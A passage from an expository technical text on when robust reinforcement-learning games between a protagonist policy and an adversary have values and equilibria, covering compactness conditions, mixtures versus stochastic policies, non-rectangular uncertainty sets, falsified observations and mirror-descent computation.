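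Semicontinuity doesn't guarantee that both players have optimal strategies. In an example from Khan and colleagues, two sellers choose locations on a street from 0 to 1, and each customer goes to the nearer seller. The first seller must stay between 0 and 0.8, and the second between 0.8 and 1. The first seller can capture almost 80% of the customers by standing just below 0.8, and the second can hold the first to 80% by standing at 0.8. But if both stand at 0.8, they split the customers equally. The game therefore has a value of 0.8, but no strategy guarantees the first seller that much.

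### Compactness on one side

For a designer who deploys only the protagonist, it is enough to control the protagonist's set. Minimax theorems by Ky Fan and Maurice Sion need compactness on only one side. Suppose that Θ is a compact metric space, that returns are bounded, and that J is upper semicontinuous in θ for each fixed ω. The adversary may have any set of strategies and mix over finitely many of them at a time. Then

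max over p of inf over q of F(p, q) = inf over q of max over p of F(p, q).

The proof first restricts the adversary to a finite set of strategies. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a 1958 theorem by Peck that a game always has a value if one player has finitely many strategies. The protagonist has an optimal mixture in this restricted game because its strategy set is compact and the return is upper semicontinuous.

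Let v be the infimum of these values over all finite sets. For each ω, the protagonist's mixtures that earn at least v against ω form a closed set. Any finite number of these sets share a member, the optimal mixture against the corresponding ω. By compactness, all the sets share a member p\*, which guarantees v against every ω. The adversary can hold the protagonist arbitrarily close to v by mixing over a suitable finite set, so v is the value.

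The adversary may be unable to achieve the value v exactly. For example, if it chooses only the strength ω ≥ 0 of a push and the return is 1/(1 + ω), the value is 0 but no push achieves it. The value may also be useless to the protagonist. In the tanh game, restricting θ to [−B, B] while leaving ω unbounded gives a value of −1, the lowest possible return.

Holzman proves a similar one-sided result for win-lose games with countably many strategies on each side. Roughly, it requires that if the protagonist has an infinite sequence of ever better strategies, some strategy is at least as good as all of them. The larger-number game doesn't meet this requirement, because there is no largest number.

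If both sets are compact and J is continuous in each player's choice separately, we can apply the one-sided theorem once for each player. Each player then has an optimal mixture, and the two mixtures form an equilibrium. The existence of an equilibrium in a zero-sum game therefore doesn't require the joint continuity that Glicksberg's theorem assumes.

### Policies that are functions

Let the state s be a number between 0 and 1 and the action a number between −1 and 1, and consider the deterministic policies sin(πs), sin(2πs), sin(3πs) and so on. We can measure the distance between two policies by the root-mean-square difference between their actions. The squared distance between any two of these policies is

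∫₀¹ (sin(nπs) − sin(mπs))² ds = ½ + ½ = 1.

The policies in this sequence are all at distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence converges. The set of all policies with actions between −1 and 1 is therefore closed and bounded in this distance but not compact.

Requiring a continuous payoff doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Every payoff function on the set of sine policies is continuous, because no sine policy has another one near it. Suppose each player chooses a sine policy and the higher frequency wins. This is the larger-number game again, now with closed and bounded strategy sets and a continuous payoff. A network that outputs sin(ws) can produce all these policies if its one weight, w, is unbounded.

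Under a weaker notion of convergence, more sequences of policies have limits, but a sequence of deterministic policies can converge to a stochastic one. For example, a deterministic policy can split the states into 2k equal intervals and play +1 and −1 on alternate ones. As k grows, the average of any continuous function of state and action approaches its average under a policy that plays +1 or −1 with equal probability in every state. The set of deterministic policies is therefore not closed under this notion of convergence.

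This can leave a game without a best deterministic policy. Suppose nature draws s uniformly, both players see it, and the return is (a − b)², where the adversary's action b(s) can change by at most L per unit of s. Because the adversary can't switch actions rapidly, the alternating policy guarantees at least 1 − L/(2k). This guarantee approaches 1 as k grows, and no policy can guarantee more than 1 because the adversary can always play 0.

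No deterministic policy guarantees exactly 1. It would have to play +1 or −1 in almost every state to earn 1 against b = 0. But any such policy is correlated with some slowly varying function, and the adversary can play a small multiple of that function to bring the return below 1. Flipping a fair coin in every state does guarantee 1. So does a mixture of two constant policies, where a single coin flip decides whether to play −1 in every state or +1 in every state.

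### Smooth policies, histories and relaxed controls

Limiting how fast a policy's action can change with the state can make a space of policies compact. Suppose the state space is compact, actions are bounded, and every policy's action changes by at most L per unit of state. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, these policies form a compact set when distance means the largest difference in action at any state, because the actions on a fine enough grid of states determine the whole policy to within any given error. With L = 100, the set includes the sine policies up to sin(31πs) but no higher frequencies. If the environment is continuous, so is the return, and Glicksberg's theorem applies when the adversary's set is also compact.

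Limiting the policies' Lipschitz constant to L excludes abrupt controllers. A policy that must switch from −1 to 1 as the state changes by 0.01 needs L to be at least 200. Networks with bounded weights and Lipschitz activation functions satisfy such a limit automatically, though L may be very large.

A policy with memory assigns a distribution over actions to each finite history, and with finitely many states and actions there are countably many such histories. In the product topology, a sequence of policies converges if its action probabilities converge at every history. The set of these policies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which says that any product of compact sets is compact. The discounted return is continuous by the same cut-off argument as for finitely many weights, since only finitely many histories are possible in the first T steps. If the adversary's policies have the same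 form, a mixed equilibrium exists. By Kuhn's theorem, each player can replace its mixture with one history-dependent stochastic policy.

Such a policy is far too large to write down in full. With two states and two actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible histories over the first 100 decisions alone. The argument also depends on discounting. Consider a policy that takes an action worth 0 for the first k steps and an action worth 1 from then on. As k grows, this policy converges to one that always earns 0, and its discounted return falls to 0. But its long-run average reward is 1 for every k, while the average for the limit policy is 0.

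With continuous states, there are uncountably many histories. Tychonoff's theorem still holds, but a limit policy may be too irregular for its average return to be defined. Relaxed controls avoid this by treating a policy as a joint distribution over states and actions, with the distribution over states held fixed. Khan and colleagues trace the idea to Young's 1937 work on the calculus of variations, and these distributions are now called Young measures. If states and actions lie in compact sets, the set of these joint distributions is compact under weak convergence. The alternating policies then converge to the fair coin.

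This repair requires the designer to accept stochastic policies, and it can break the joint continuity of the return. Suppose both players use the same alternating policy and the return is the product ab of their actions. Their actions always match, so the return is 1 for every k, but in the limit each player flips its own coin and the expected return is 0.

The return is still continuous in each player's policy when the other player's policy is fixed, so applying the one-sided theorem to each player gives a mixed equilibrium. The same reasoning extends to many steps if the dynamics are noisy enough, for example if the next state has a bounded density that varies continuously with the actions. Deterministic dynamics may not satisfy this.

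### Approximate equilibria without compactness

Wald also found a condition that ignores weights and topologies and compares policies only by their returns. Define the distance between two policies as the largest difference in return that any adversary strategy can produce:

d(θ, θ′) = sup over ω of |J(θ, ω) − J(θ′, ω)|.

The policy set is totally bounded if, for every ε > 0, it contains finitely many policies such that every other policy is within ε of one of them. If the set is totally bounded, the game has a value. Restricting the protagonist to those finitely many policies gives a game with some value v₀. The full game's max-min value is at least v₀, because the protagonist has more choices. Its min-max value is at most v₀ + ε, because no policy earns over ε more than the nearest policy in the finite set. The max-min and min-max values therefore differ by at most ε for every ε > 0, so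 they are equal.

This condition can hold even when the weights are unbounded. If the return depends on θ only through tanh θ, and varies continuously with tanh θ at the same rate for every ω, then all very large weights have nearly the same effect and a finite set of policies covers them. The return tanh(θ − ω) fails the condition because two widely separated values of θ give returns that differ by almost 2 against an ω between them. The Sion–Wolfe game also fails it because any two different values of x are at distance 2. With α ≠ ½, the distances are just as large, but Aspect and Ewerhart still find a value, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

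However, optimal strategies may not exist. If the return is tanh θ, for example, the value is 1, but no finite weight θ achieves it. For every ε > 0, there is still an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. This may be all a designer needs, since a trained network is never exactly optimal.

### Changing the game

Adding an entropy term, which rewards randomness, to each player's objective can also produce an equilibrium on unbounded spaces. An and Wang (2026) say in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* that a mixed equilibrium "usually exists" with this term. Glicksberg's theorem covers the compact case, and other work covers more general spaces.

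"Usually" matters here. With roles matched to robust training, the protagonist's equilibrium density must be proportional to

exp(β × average return of θ against q),

where β > 0 is larger when the entropy term is weaker. If returns are bounded, this expression never falls below some positive number, so its integral over all of ℝⁿ is infinite and it cannot be a probability density. Entropy alone therefore never gives an equilibrium when returns are bounded and weights are not. A penalty on large weights solves the problem by making the density fall off at a distance.

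Khan and colleagues propose a more radical change. Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that the probability of a union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of events. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many events, and prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium. In the larger-number game, a player can then use a "distribution" that gives probability 0 to every finite set of integers, as if choosing a number larger than every integer.

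But when both players do this, their strategies no longer determine the payoff. Every number from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff, and limits of finite versions of the game give −1, 0 or 1, depending on which player can name the larger numbers. In the Sion–Wolfe game, Khan and colleagues find equilibria with values 2/5 and 1/3 from different finite approximations. They conclude that a game on a continuum isn't fully specified until one says which large finite game it represents.

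Aspect and Ewerhart object that such approaches do not solve the original game. The approaches also have a practical problem in robust training, because no computer can draw a policy from a distribution that gives every finite set probability 0.

In the table below, returns are bounded and discounted, and the adversary's set meets the same conditions as the protagonist's except where noted.

| Policy class | Topology or distance | Hypothesis met | Conclusion |
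|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary policies, finite states and actions | Difference in action probabilities | Compact set, continuous return | Mixed equilibrium |
| Networks with closed and bounded weights, continuous return | Distance between weights | Compact set, continuous return | Mixed equilibrium, possibly dependent on the bounds |
| Networks with unbounded weights, continuous return | Distance between weights | Continuous return only | Possibly no value, as with tanh(θ − ω) |
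| Networks with closed and bounded weights, return with jumps | Distance between weights | Compact set only | Possibly no value, as in the Sion–Wolfe game; a value if the return is semicontinuous |
| All deterministic policies on continuous states, bounded actions | Root-mean-square difference in actions | Closed and bounded set, not compact | No general guarantee |
| Equally Lipschitz policies, continuous environment | Largest difference in actions | Compact set (Arzelà–Ascoli), continuous return | Mixed equilibrium within this class |
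| History-dependent policies, finite states and actions | Product topology | Compact set (Tychonoff), continuous return | Mixed equilibrium |
| Relaxed controls, compact states and actions, sufficiently noisy dynamics | Weak convergence of state-action distributions | Compact set, return continuous in each policy separately | Mixed equilibrium |
| Any compact policy set, with any set for the adversary | Weak convergence of the protagonist's mixtures | Return upper semicontinuous in the policy | A value, which the adversary may not attain |
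| Any totally bounded policy set, with any set for the adversary | Largest difference in return | Wald's condition | A value and approximate equilibria, possibly no exact one |

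## When a mixture of policies guarantees more than a stochastic policy

Even when a mixed equilibrium exists, a single stochastic policy may guarantee the protagonist just as much as a mixture, as it does for every convex, compact, rectangular uncertainty set. To find out when a mixture guarantees more, we can compare how often mixtures and stochastic policies visit each state.

### Visit frequencies under a known transition rule

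The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t).

The expected return is the sum, over all states s and actions a, of μ(s, a) times the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return.

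Grand-Clément calls these numbers state-action frequencies and shows that they satisfy one equation for each state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ over s and a of P(s, a, s′)μ(s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The left side is the discounted time spent in s′, and the right side counts the arrivals. Every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which plays action a in state s with probability

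π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

(In states that the process never visits, the policy can do anything.)

The occupancy measure of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' occupancy measures. Because the equations are linear, this average also solves them, and the formula turns it into a single stationary policy with the same return. Therefore, if the transition rule is known, a stationary policy can match the return of any mixture.

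In the earlier example, one policy stops and another continues to a second state. Each is worth 1, but averaging their action probabilities gave a policy worth only 0.75. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a stationary policy that matches an equal mixture of the two. The mixture stops half the time, and it reaches the second state only when it has drawn the policy that plays the good action there. The matching stationary policy therefore stops or continues with equal probability in the first state and always plays the good action in the second, for a return of 1.

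In general, the matching policy averages the members' action probabilities in each state, giving more weight to members that visit the state more often. How often they visit it depends on the transition rule, so the matching policy may differ between rules. A protagonist that doesn't know the rule can't tell which matching policy to use.

### Two choices that must match

The following game shows how much this can reduce the guaranteed return. The protagonist passes through two states and chooses left or right in each. The adversary secretly picks the correct side in advance, and it is the same in both states. A wrong choice ends the run with a return of 0, and two correct choices give a return of 1. We omit discounting because a run has at most two steps.

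Suppose a stationary policy plays left with probability x in the first state and y in the second. It earns xy if left is correct and (1 − x)(1 − y) if right is correct. The product of these two returns is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller return is at most ¼. Flipping a fair coin in each state guarantees exactly ¼.

Now suppose the protagonist chooses between "always left" and "always right" with a fair coin before play. Whichever side is correct, the protagonist draws the correct policy half the time, so the mixture guarantees ½. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that picks the correct side with a fair coin makes the first choice wrong half the time.

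If left is correct, the mixture reaches the second state only when it draws "always left", so the stationary policy that matches it flips a coin in the first state and always plays left in the second. If right is correct, the matching policy likewise flips a coin in the first state but always plays right in the second. Each of these stationary policies earns ½ when its side is correct and nothing when the other side is correct.

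The gap widens as the run gets longer. With n states in a row, the best stationary policy guarantees 1/2ⁿ, which is less than 0.001 for ten states, while the mixture still guarantees ½.

A policy with memory can match the mixture's guarantee of ½ by flipping a coin to choose its action in the first state and repeating that action in the second.

### Drawing a rule at random and averaging the rules

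If the adversary may choose the correct side separately in each state, the mixture's advantage disappears. The adversary can flip a fair coin for each state, which makes every choice correct with probability ½ whatever the protagonist remembers, so every policy and every mixture is worth at most ¼. The mixture of "always left" and "always right" guarantees 0, because both policies earn nothing if the adversary makes left correct in the first state and right in the second.

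The advantage also disappears if the adversary may use the average of the two transition rules. Under the averaged rule, both actions succeed with probability ½ in each state, regardless of what happened before, so every policy earns ¼.

An adversary that draws one of the two rules with a fair coin is much weaker. Against it, "always left" earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of ½. Under the averaged rule, the same policy earns only ½ × ½ = ¼. This is because an action that succeeds in the first state will succeed again in the second when the adversary draws one rule for the whole run, while under the averaged rule the first success doesn't help predict the second.

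Replacing an uncertainty set with the set of all weighted averages of its members can therefore make the adversary stronger. A designer who does this to satisfy a theorem that requires a convex set may solve a harder problem than the real one.

The right choice depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* gives the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind can change the probability of drift from moment to moment. A designer who trains the drone in simulation should therefore sample the dent's drift probability once per flight. Resampling it at every step would train the drone for a different problem, in which it can't use earlier drift to predict later drift.

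Both convexity and rectangularity are needed to rule out a gain from mixing. In an example without convexity, a single state repeats as long as the protagonist chooses the correct side, which is either always left or always right. Each correct choice gives a reward of 1, a wrong choice ends the run, and γ = 0.9. The uncertainty set contains only these two rules, so it isn't convex, but it is rectangular because only one state is uncertain. Flipping a fair coin at every step guarantees an expected return of 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91, the most a stationary policy can guarantee. A fair mixture of "always left" and "always right" guarantees 5.

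A variant of the two-state game shows what happens without rectangularity. The adversary chooses any number p between 0 and 1, and in both states left succeeds with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. The adversary's set of choices is convex because it includes all the averages. A fair coin flip at the start determines whether the protagonist plays this game or enters a side branch, where it has no choices and receives 1 if an event with probability p is followed by one with probability 1 − p.

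The mixture of "always left" and "always right" now has an expected return of

½[½p² + ½(1 − p)²] + ½p(1 − p) = ¼(p + 1 − p)² = ¼

for every p. A stationary policy can guarantee only ⅛, because at p = 0 and p = 1 the side branch pays nothing and the two-state game is the same as before. Choosing p = ½ no longer helps the adversary, because what it saves in the game it loses in the side branch.

### What a policy with memory can replace

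In the two-state game, a single policy could replace the mixture by remembering one action. More generally, if a player has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed and every action it has taken, then for any mixture of policies there is a single history-dependent stochastic policy that produces the same distribution over histories, whatever the opponent does. Harold Kuhn proved this for finite games in 1953, and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite games in 1964. Conversely, every history-dependent stochastic policy is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic policies.

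To construct the single policy, let wᵢ be the probability of drawing policy i. For a history h, let cᵢ(h) be the product of the probabilities with which policy i takes the actions in h, and let T(h) be the product of the probabilities of everything else in h, such as the starting state and the transitions. The probability of drawing policy i and then observing h is wᵢcᵢ(h)T(h). Given that h has occurred, the probability that policy i was the one drawn is therefore

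wᵢcᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(h).

The single policy averages the members' action probabilities using these weights. T(h) cancels out, so the same policy matches the mixture under every transition rule.

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, which many histories may lead to. To find how likely each member is in that state, we add up the probabilities of all those histories. Because T(h) differs from one history to another, it no longer cancels, so the matching stationary policy can depend on the rule.

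Conversely, a mixture can reproduce any stochastic policy. Before play, the player draws an action for every possible history, using the stochastic policy's probabilities, then follows the resulting list. Each such list is a deterministic policy, so drawing one at random gives a mixture of deterministic policies.

The equivalence assumes that the adversary gets information about which policy was drawn only from the moves that follow. If it sees the draw directly, the mixture can lose its advantage.

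Without memory, either step-by-step randomising or mixing over deterministic policies can guarantee more, depending on the game. In the two-state game, the mixture guarantees ½ and the stochastic policy ¼. In the earlier example where the adversary could trap the protagonist in the starting state, a stationary stochastic policy guaranteed 0.845, while the best mixture of the two deterministic stationary policies guaranteed ⅔. Mixtures whose members may themselves be stochastic include both kinds of policy, so the best of them guarantees at least as much as either.

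For a neural network without memory, the simplest way to get the benefit of a mixture is to draw a random number at the start of each episode and give it to the network as an extra input at every step. The network can then behave like a different policy for each value of that number.

### Learning from the first outcome

A policy with memory can also do something that no mixture of stationary policies can. In Grand-Clément's example with the good and bad states, the adversary picks one of two transition rules in advance, and the best stationary policy guarantees about 2.37 at γ = 0.9.

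An equal mixture of the two policies that always repeat one action also guarantees about 2.37. It earns 4.74 if it draws the policy with the right action and nothing otherwise. No mixture of stationary policies guarantees more. In this example, the process returns to the starting state every second step whatever the protagonist does, so all the members of a mixture visit that state equally often. The same stationary policy therefore matches the mixture under both rules, and the mixture can't guarantee more than that policy.

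A policy that observes the first outcome can choose correctly from then on. The table below shows the best guarantee with and without randomising.

| | Stationary policy | Policy that learns from the first outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 3.84 |
| Randomised | 2.37 | 4.29 |

A deterministic policy that learns loses at most the first reward, 0.9. Randomising the first choice halves that loss on average. By Kuhn's theorem, the policy with value 4.29 is equivalent to a fair mixture of two deterministic learners that start with different actions. Mixing therefore still helps, but only by 0.45, and the policies in the mixture must be able to learn.

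If only the long-run average reward matters, even the reward lost on the first guess makes no difference. In the example, a learner's average approaches ½ per step, the same as if the rule were given from the start, while the best stationary policy guarantees only ¼.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove a general version of this result for an adversary that must commit to one transition rule for the whole of play. They measure a policy's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best average reward possible under the true rule. If the regret grows more slowly than time, uniformly over all the rules in the uncertainty set, then the average loss per step shrinks to zero and the policy's average reward is as high as if it had known the rule. No other policy can have a better guarantee, so the max-min and min-max values are equal, even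 if the uncertainty set is not rectangular or convex.

The result also requires that the protagonist can recover from its mistakes. Wang and Si assume weak communication, which means that each state can be reached from every other under some policy, except for states that the process eventually leaves under every policy. Without such a condition, there may be no policy that learns well enough, and they construct a case in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. The two-state matching game also fails the condition, because one wrong choice ends the run before the protagonist can use what it has learned.

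A policy can lose heavily early on and still have a good long-run average. Ordinary learning algorithms never stop exploring, so their total shortfall from the guaranteed average can keep growing. Wang and Si avoid this with a policy that starts each stage by playing optimally against the worst transition rule, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions fit that rule. If they don't, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. Later stages are longer and their tests give fewer false alarms. The expected shortfall then stays below a fixed bound however long the process runs.

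### Why linked states make the worst case hard to find

The two-state game is easy to solve because it has only two transition rules. In larger problems, links between states can make it hard even to evaluate a single policy.

Such links are common when the uncertainty comes from data. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that for large samples, the smallest confidence sets for estimated transition probabilities are ellipsoids around the maximum-likelihood estimate. An ellipsoid limits the combined error, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in other states. A rectangular set that contains the ellipsoid must also include cases where every estimate is badly wrong at once.

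*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the excess grows exponentially with the number of states. The geometry is that of a ball inside the smallest cube that contains it. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

Using the exact set is less cautious but much harder. The robust Bellman equation no longer gives the right answer, because it lets the adversary choose separately in each state. In the two-state game it gives ¼, although a policy with memory guarantees ½.

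Grand-Clément's proof that evaluation is NP-hard shows how linked states cause the difficulty. It encodes the search for a route through a network with n nodes. The process moves along the network's directed edges and gives a reward of 1 on each visit to the starting node. The protagonist has no choices, and the adversary sets the probability of following each edge to make visits to the start as rare as possible. If it could set these probabilities separately at each node, it could look for a loop that never leads back to the start, which is easy to find if one exists.

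An extra condition rules this out by requiring the transition probabilities into each node to sum to 1. The average time between visits to the start is then at most n steps, and the discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can achieve this minimum only if every return to the start takes exactly n steps, which requires a route that visits every node once before returning. Finding the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a route exists, which is NP-hard.

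Li and colleagues cite a stronger result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. Unless P = NP, no algorithm for general non-rectangular sets can evaluate a policy in time that grows polynomially with the problem size and the number of digits of accuracy.

Approximate solutions are still possible. Li and colleagues find the global worst case with Langevin dynamics, the same kind of noisy gradient method that Kamalaruban and colleagues use for training, but this is slow. They also give a faster method whose error depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. With these methods, they compute a policy within ε of the best in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴. However, they consider only stationary policies, and in the example with the side branch, the best stationary policy guarantees ⅛, half as much as the mixture.

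Kumar and colleagues argue that some non-rectangular sets may be easier. The hardness proof by Wiesemann and colleagues uses uncertainty sets with many separate linear constraints, whereas a ball around the estimated transition rule has only one limit on the total error. Kumar and colleagues treat this limit as a budget that the adversary divides among the state-action pairs. For any given division, the remaining problem is sa-rectangular and has a known solution, so only the division needs to be optimised. This removes one reason to expect the problem to be hard, but does not prove that it is easy in general.

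Randomising does not always help when states are linked. Goyal and Grand-Clement study a model in which every row of the transition table is a fixed weighted average of a few shared probability distributions, called factors. The adversary chooses each factor separately, and one factor can affect many states. For given values of the next states, the worst choice of a factor is the one with the lowest expected value, whichever state or action uses it. The adversary therefore doesn't need to know the protagonist's action, and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal. In the two-state game, the adversary's best choice does depend on the action, because the rule that is worst for left is best for right.

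### Partial and false observations

So far the protagonist has always known the current state. When it sees only part of the state, it needs memory to work out which state it is in, and the rules about when the adversary acts matter even more.

In fully observed problems with sa-rectangular sets, the adversary gains nothing by changing the transition rule during an episode. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* shows that the adversary can gain from this when the protagonist sees only part of the state. In one sa-rectangular example, the protagonist can guarantee 66⅔ if the adversary must fix the probabilities at the start, but only 65½ if the adversary can choose again later and so adapt to what has happened so far.

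The order of moves can matter far more. In another of the paper's examples, the protagonist guarantees 150 by flipping a coin if the adversary must choose the probabilities before it sees the action. If the adversary sees the action first, the guarantee falls to 30. (In this example the protagonist sees the full state, but the uncertainty set is not rectangular.)

The paper proves that an equilibrium exists for problems with a fixed number of steps, whatever the timing rules, but leaves open the case of infinitely many discounted steps. That case is difficult because the adversary may have infinitely many transition rules to choose from at each step.

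An adversary that falsifies observations has only finitely many choices if the number of states is finite. In the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary sees the true state and reports either that state or another from a permitted list. They showed that there may be no stationary policy that is best from every starting state, but left open whether memory would help.

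*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) proves that it doesn't, using the same example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99. A policy that always plays a₁ earns 0 from state s₁ and the maximum of 100 from s₂ and s₃. A policy that flips a coin at every step earns 50 from every state. A policy that is best from every starting state must therefore guarantee at least 50 from s₁ and 100 from the other two.

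To earn anything from s₁ when the reports are true, the policy must at some point play a₂ after a series of reports of s₁. If the true state is s₃, the adversary can send the same reports. The policy then sometimes plays a₂ in s₃, where that action reduces its reward, so it can't guarantee 100. By Kuhn's theorem, no mixture of policies can guarantee 100 either.

However, Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists once the distribution over starting states is fixed, even with infinitely many discounted steps. They cut the game off after N steps, which leaves finitely many deterministic plans. Von Neumann's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixtures of these plans, and Kuhn's theorem turns each mixture into a history-dependent stochastic policy. As N grows, a subsequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the full game, so a player with perfect recall doesn't need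 a mixture.

To compute an approximate equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two half-steps, one where the adversary chooses the report and one where the protagonist chooses its action. This turns the problem into a known type of game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part of it. An existing algorithm, heuristic search value iteration, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value for each belief the protagonist might hold about the true state. It explores the game until the bounds for the starting belief are close enough.

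Kaplowitz and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a two-step game that they could solve by hand. The game is worth 0.25 to the protagonist when both sides use memoryless policies, but 0 when both have memory, because the adversary can then adapt its false report to the protagonist's first action. The algorithm found the correct value.

On random game trees, the average running time rose from 1.5 seconds for six-step games to 52 seconds for eight-step games. A ten-step game with 3.1 million states took about 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Longer games quickly become too large for this method because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

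The last test used twelve decisions in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. In the standard version, the best sequence of actions did not depend on the observations, so the adversary could do no harm by falsifying them. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started the protagonist in one of two situations with similar screens, and the adversary could make it mistake one for the other. The protagonist earned 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 when both sides were memoryless, and 0.817 when both had memory.

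Giving both sides memory thus helped the protagonist in Freeway and hurt it in the two-step game. These comparisons don't show how much the protagonist would gain from memory if the adversary's set of strategies stayed the same. In that case, the protagonist's best guarantee couldn't fall, because it could still use all its old policies.

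## Whether a mixed equilibrium can be computed

No computer can store a mixture of infinitely many policies, but a designer who accepts a small error needs only finitely many. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and N representative adversaries cover every disturbance of interest. Draw n policies independently from the protagonist's equilibrium mixture and play each with probability 1/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that these n policies earn over ε less than the equilibrium mixture against a given adversary is at most exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens against at least one of the N adversaries is at most N exp(−2nε²), which is below 1 if

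n > ln N / (2ε²).

For N = 10⁶ adversaries and ε = 0.05, at least one set of 2,764 policies comes within ε of the equilibrium mixture against every adversary. A random draw of 3,685 policies does so at least 99% of the time.

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, describing the adversary more finely raises it only slightly. If ten grid values represent each of the adversary's parameters, the bound is 4,606 policies for ten parameters and about 460,000 for 1,000. The grid adds its own error to ε. The bound does not depend on the number of weights in the protagonist's networks. It can also be far too high, since two policies are enough for the interval game with return (θ − ω)².

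Storing 2,764 networks is manageable, since they take about 1.1 gigabytes if each has 100,000 32-bit weights. Finding them is harder, because the argument relies on drawing the policies from an equilibrium that the designer does not yet know.

### Mirror descent on distributions

In a finite game, both players can approach an equilibrium by repeatedly shifting probability toward choices that currently do well. Each player multiplies the probability of every choice by a factor that grows exponentially with that choice's expected payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Hsieh and colleagues extended this method, called entropic mirror descent, to distributions over network weights.

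In round t, let gₜ(θ) be the average return of policy θ against the adversary's distribution qₜ, and hₜ(ω) the average return of the protagonist's distribution pₜ against ω. The new densities are

pₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ pₜ(θ) exp(ηgₜ(θ)) and qₜ₊₁(ω) ∝ qₜ(ω) exp(−ηhₜ(ω)),

where η is the step size. To see why this works, we can measure how far the players are from any comparison strategies p and q. The relative entropy D(p, r) is the average of ln(p/r) under p. It is zero when p = r and positive otherwise. The update rule gives

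D(p, pₜ) − D(p, pₜ₊₁) = ηF(p, qₜ) − ln Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the average of exp(ηgₜ) under pₜ. If gₜ always lies between −M and M, then ln Zₜ is at most ηF(pₜ, qₜ) + η²M²/2. Therefore

η[F(p, qₜ) − F(pₜ, qₜ)] ≤ D(p, pₜ) − D(p, pₜ₊₁) + η²M²/2.

In words, whenever p would have earned much more than pₜ, the update moves the protagonist closer to p. The adversary's update satisfies the matching inequality. If we add the two and sum over T rounds, the intermediate relative entropies cancel. Dividing by ηT leaves

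F(p, q̄) − F(p̄, q) ≤ D₀/(ηT) + ηM²,

where p̄ and q̄ are the players' average distributions over the T rounds and D₀ = D(p, p₁) + D(q, q₁). Choosing η = √(D₀/T)/M makes the right side 2M√(D₀/T), so the error shrinks like T^(−1/2).

Hsieh and colleagues prove this rate for mirror descent and a faster rate of T^(−1) for a variant called mirror-prox. In mirror-prox, both players take a trial step, compute the payoffs there, then return to where they started and use those payoffs to take the real step. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds with mirror descent, but only ten times as many with mirror-prox. However, the faster rate requires exact payoffs. In reinforcement learning, payoffs are estimated from simulated episodes, and the noise in these estimates gives both methods a rate of T^(−1/2).

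Hsieh and colleagues measure error as the distance between the return at the averaged distributions and the value of the game. This error can be zero even when the players are far from equilibrium. In the interval game, θ = 1 against ω = 0 returns 1, which is the value of the game, but the adversary could reduce the return to 0 by switching to ω = 1. The duality gap, the sum of what both players could gain by best-responding, is a safer measure, and in this example it is 1. The inequality above bounds the duality gap if we take p and q to be the best responses to q̄ and p̄.

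### When the equilibrium sits on isolated points

The constant D₀ can be infinite. A distribution with a density gives every single point probability zero, so the relative entropy between it and a strategy that gives some points positive probability is infinite. In the interval game, the protagonist's equilibrium strategy uses only −1 and +1 and the adversary's uses only 0, so the bound and the recommended step size are both infinite for any starting density.

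Comparing the players with slightly blurred strategies instead solves this problem. Suppose each player has d parameters between −1 and 1 and starts from the uniform distribution. Let J be Lipschitz with constant L, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one parameter. Replace a single policy with the uniform distribution over a small cube of side r that contains it. This changes the return by at most Lr, and the relative entropy from the uniform start is d ln(2/r), which is finite. For a mixture, we can blur each policy in the same way, and both bounds still hold. Blurring both players' best responses gives

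duality gap ≤ 2Lr + 2M√(2d ln(2/r)/T).

In the interval game, L = 4. Subtracting 2 from every return does not affect the updates, so we can take M = 2. With r = 0.001, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 29,000 rounds. With ten parameters per player and the same L and M, that guarantee requires about 290,000 rounds.

The number of rounds therefore grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But each player must update a density over its whole parameter space in every round, and storing that density on a grid leads to the same exponential growth as in the grid algorithm.

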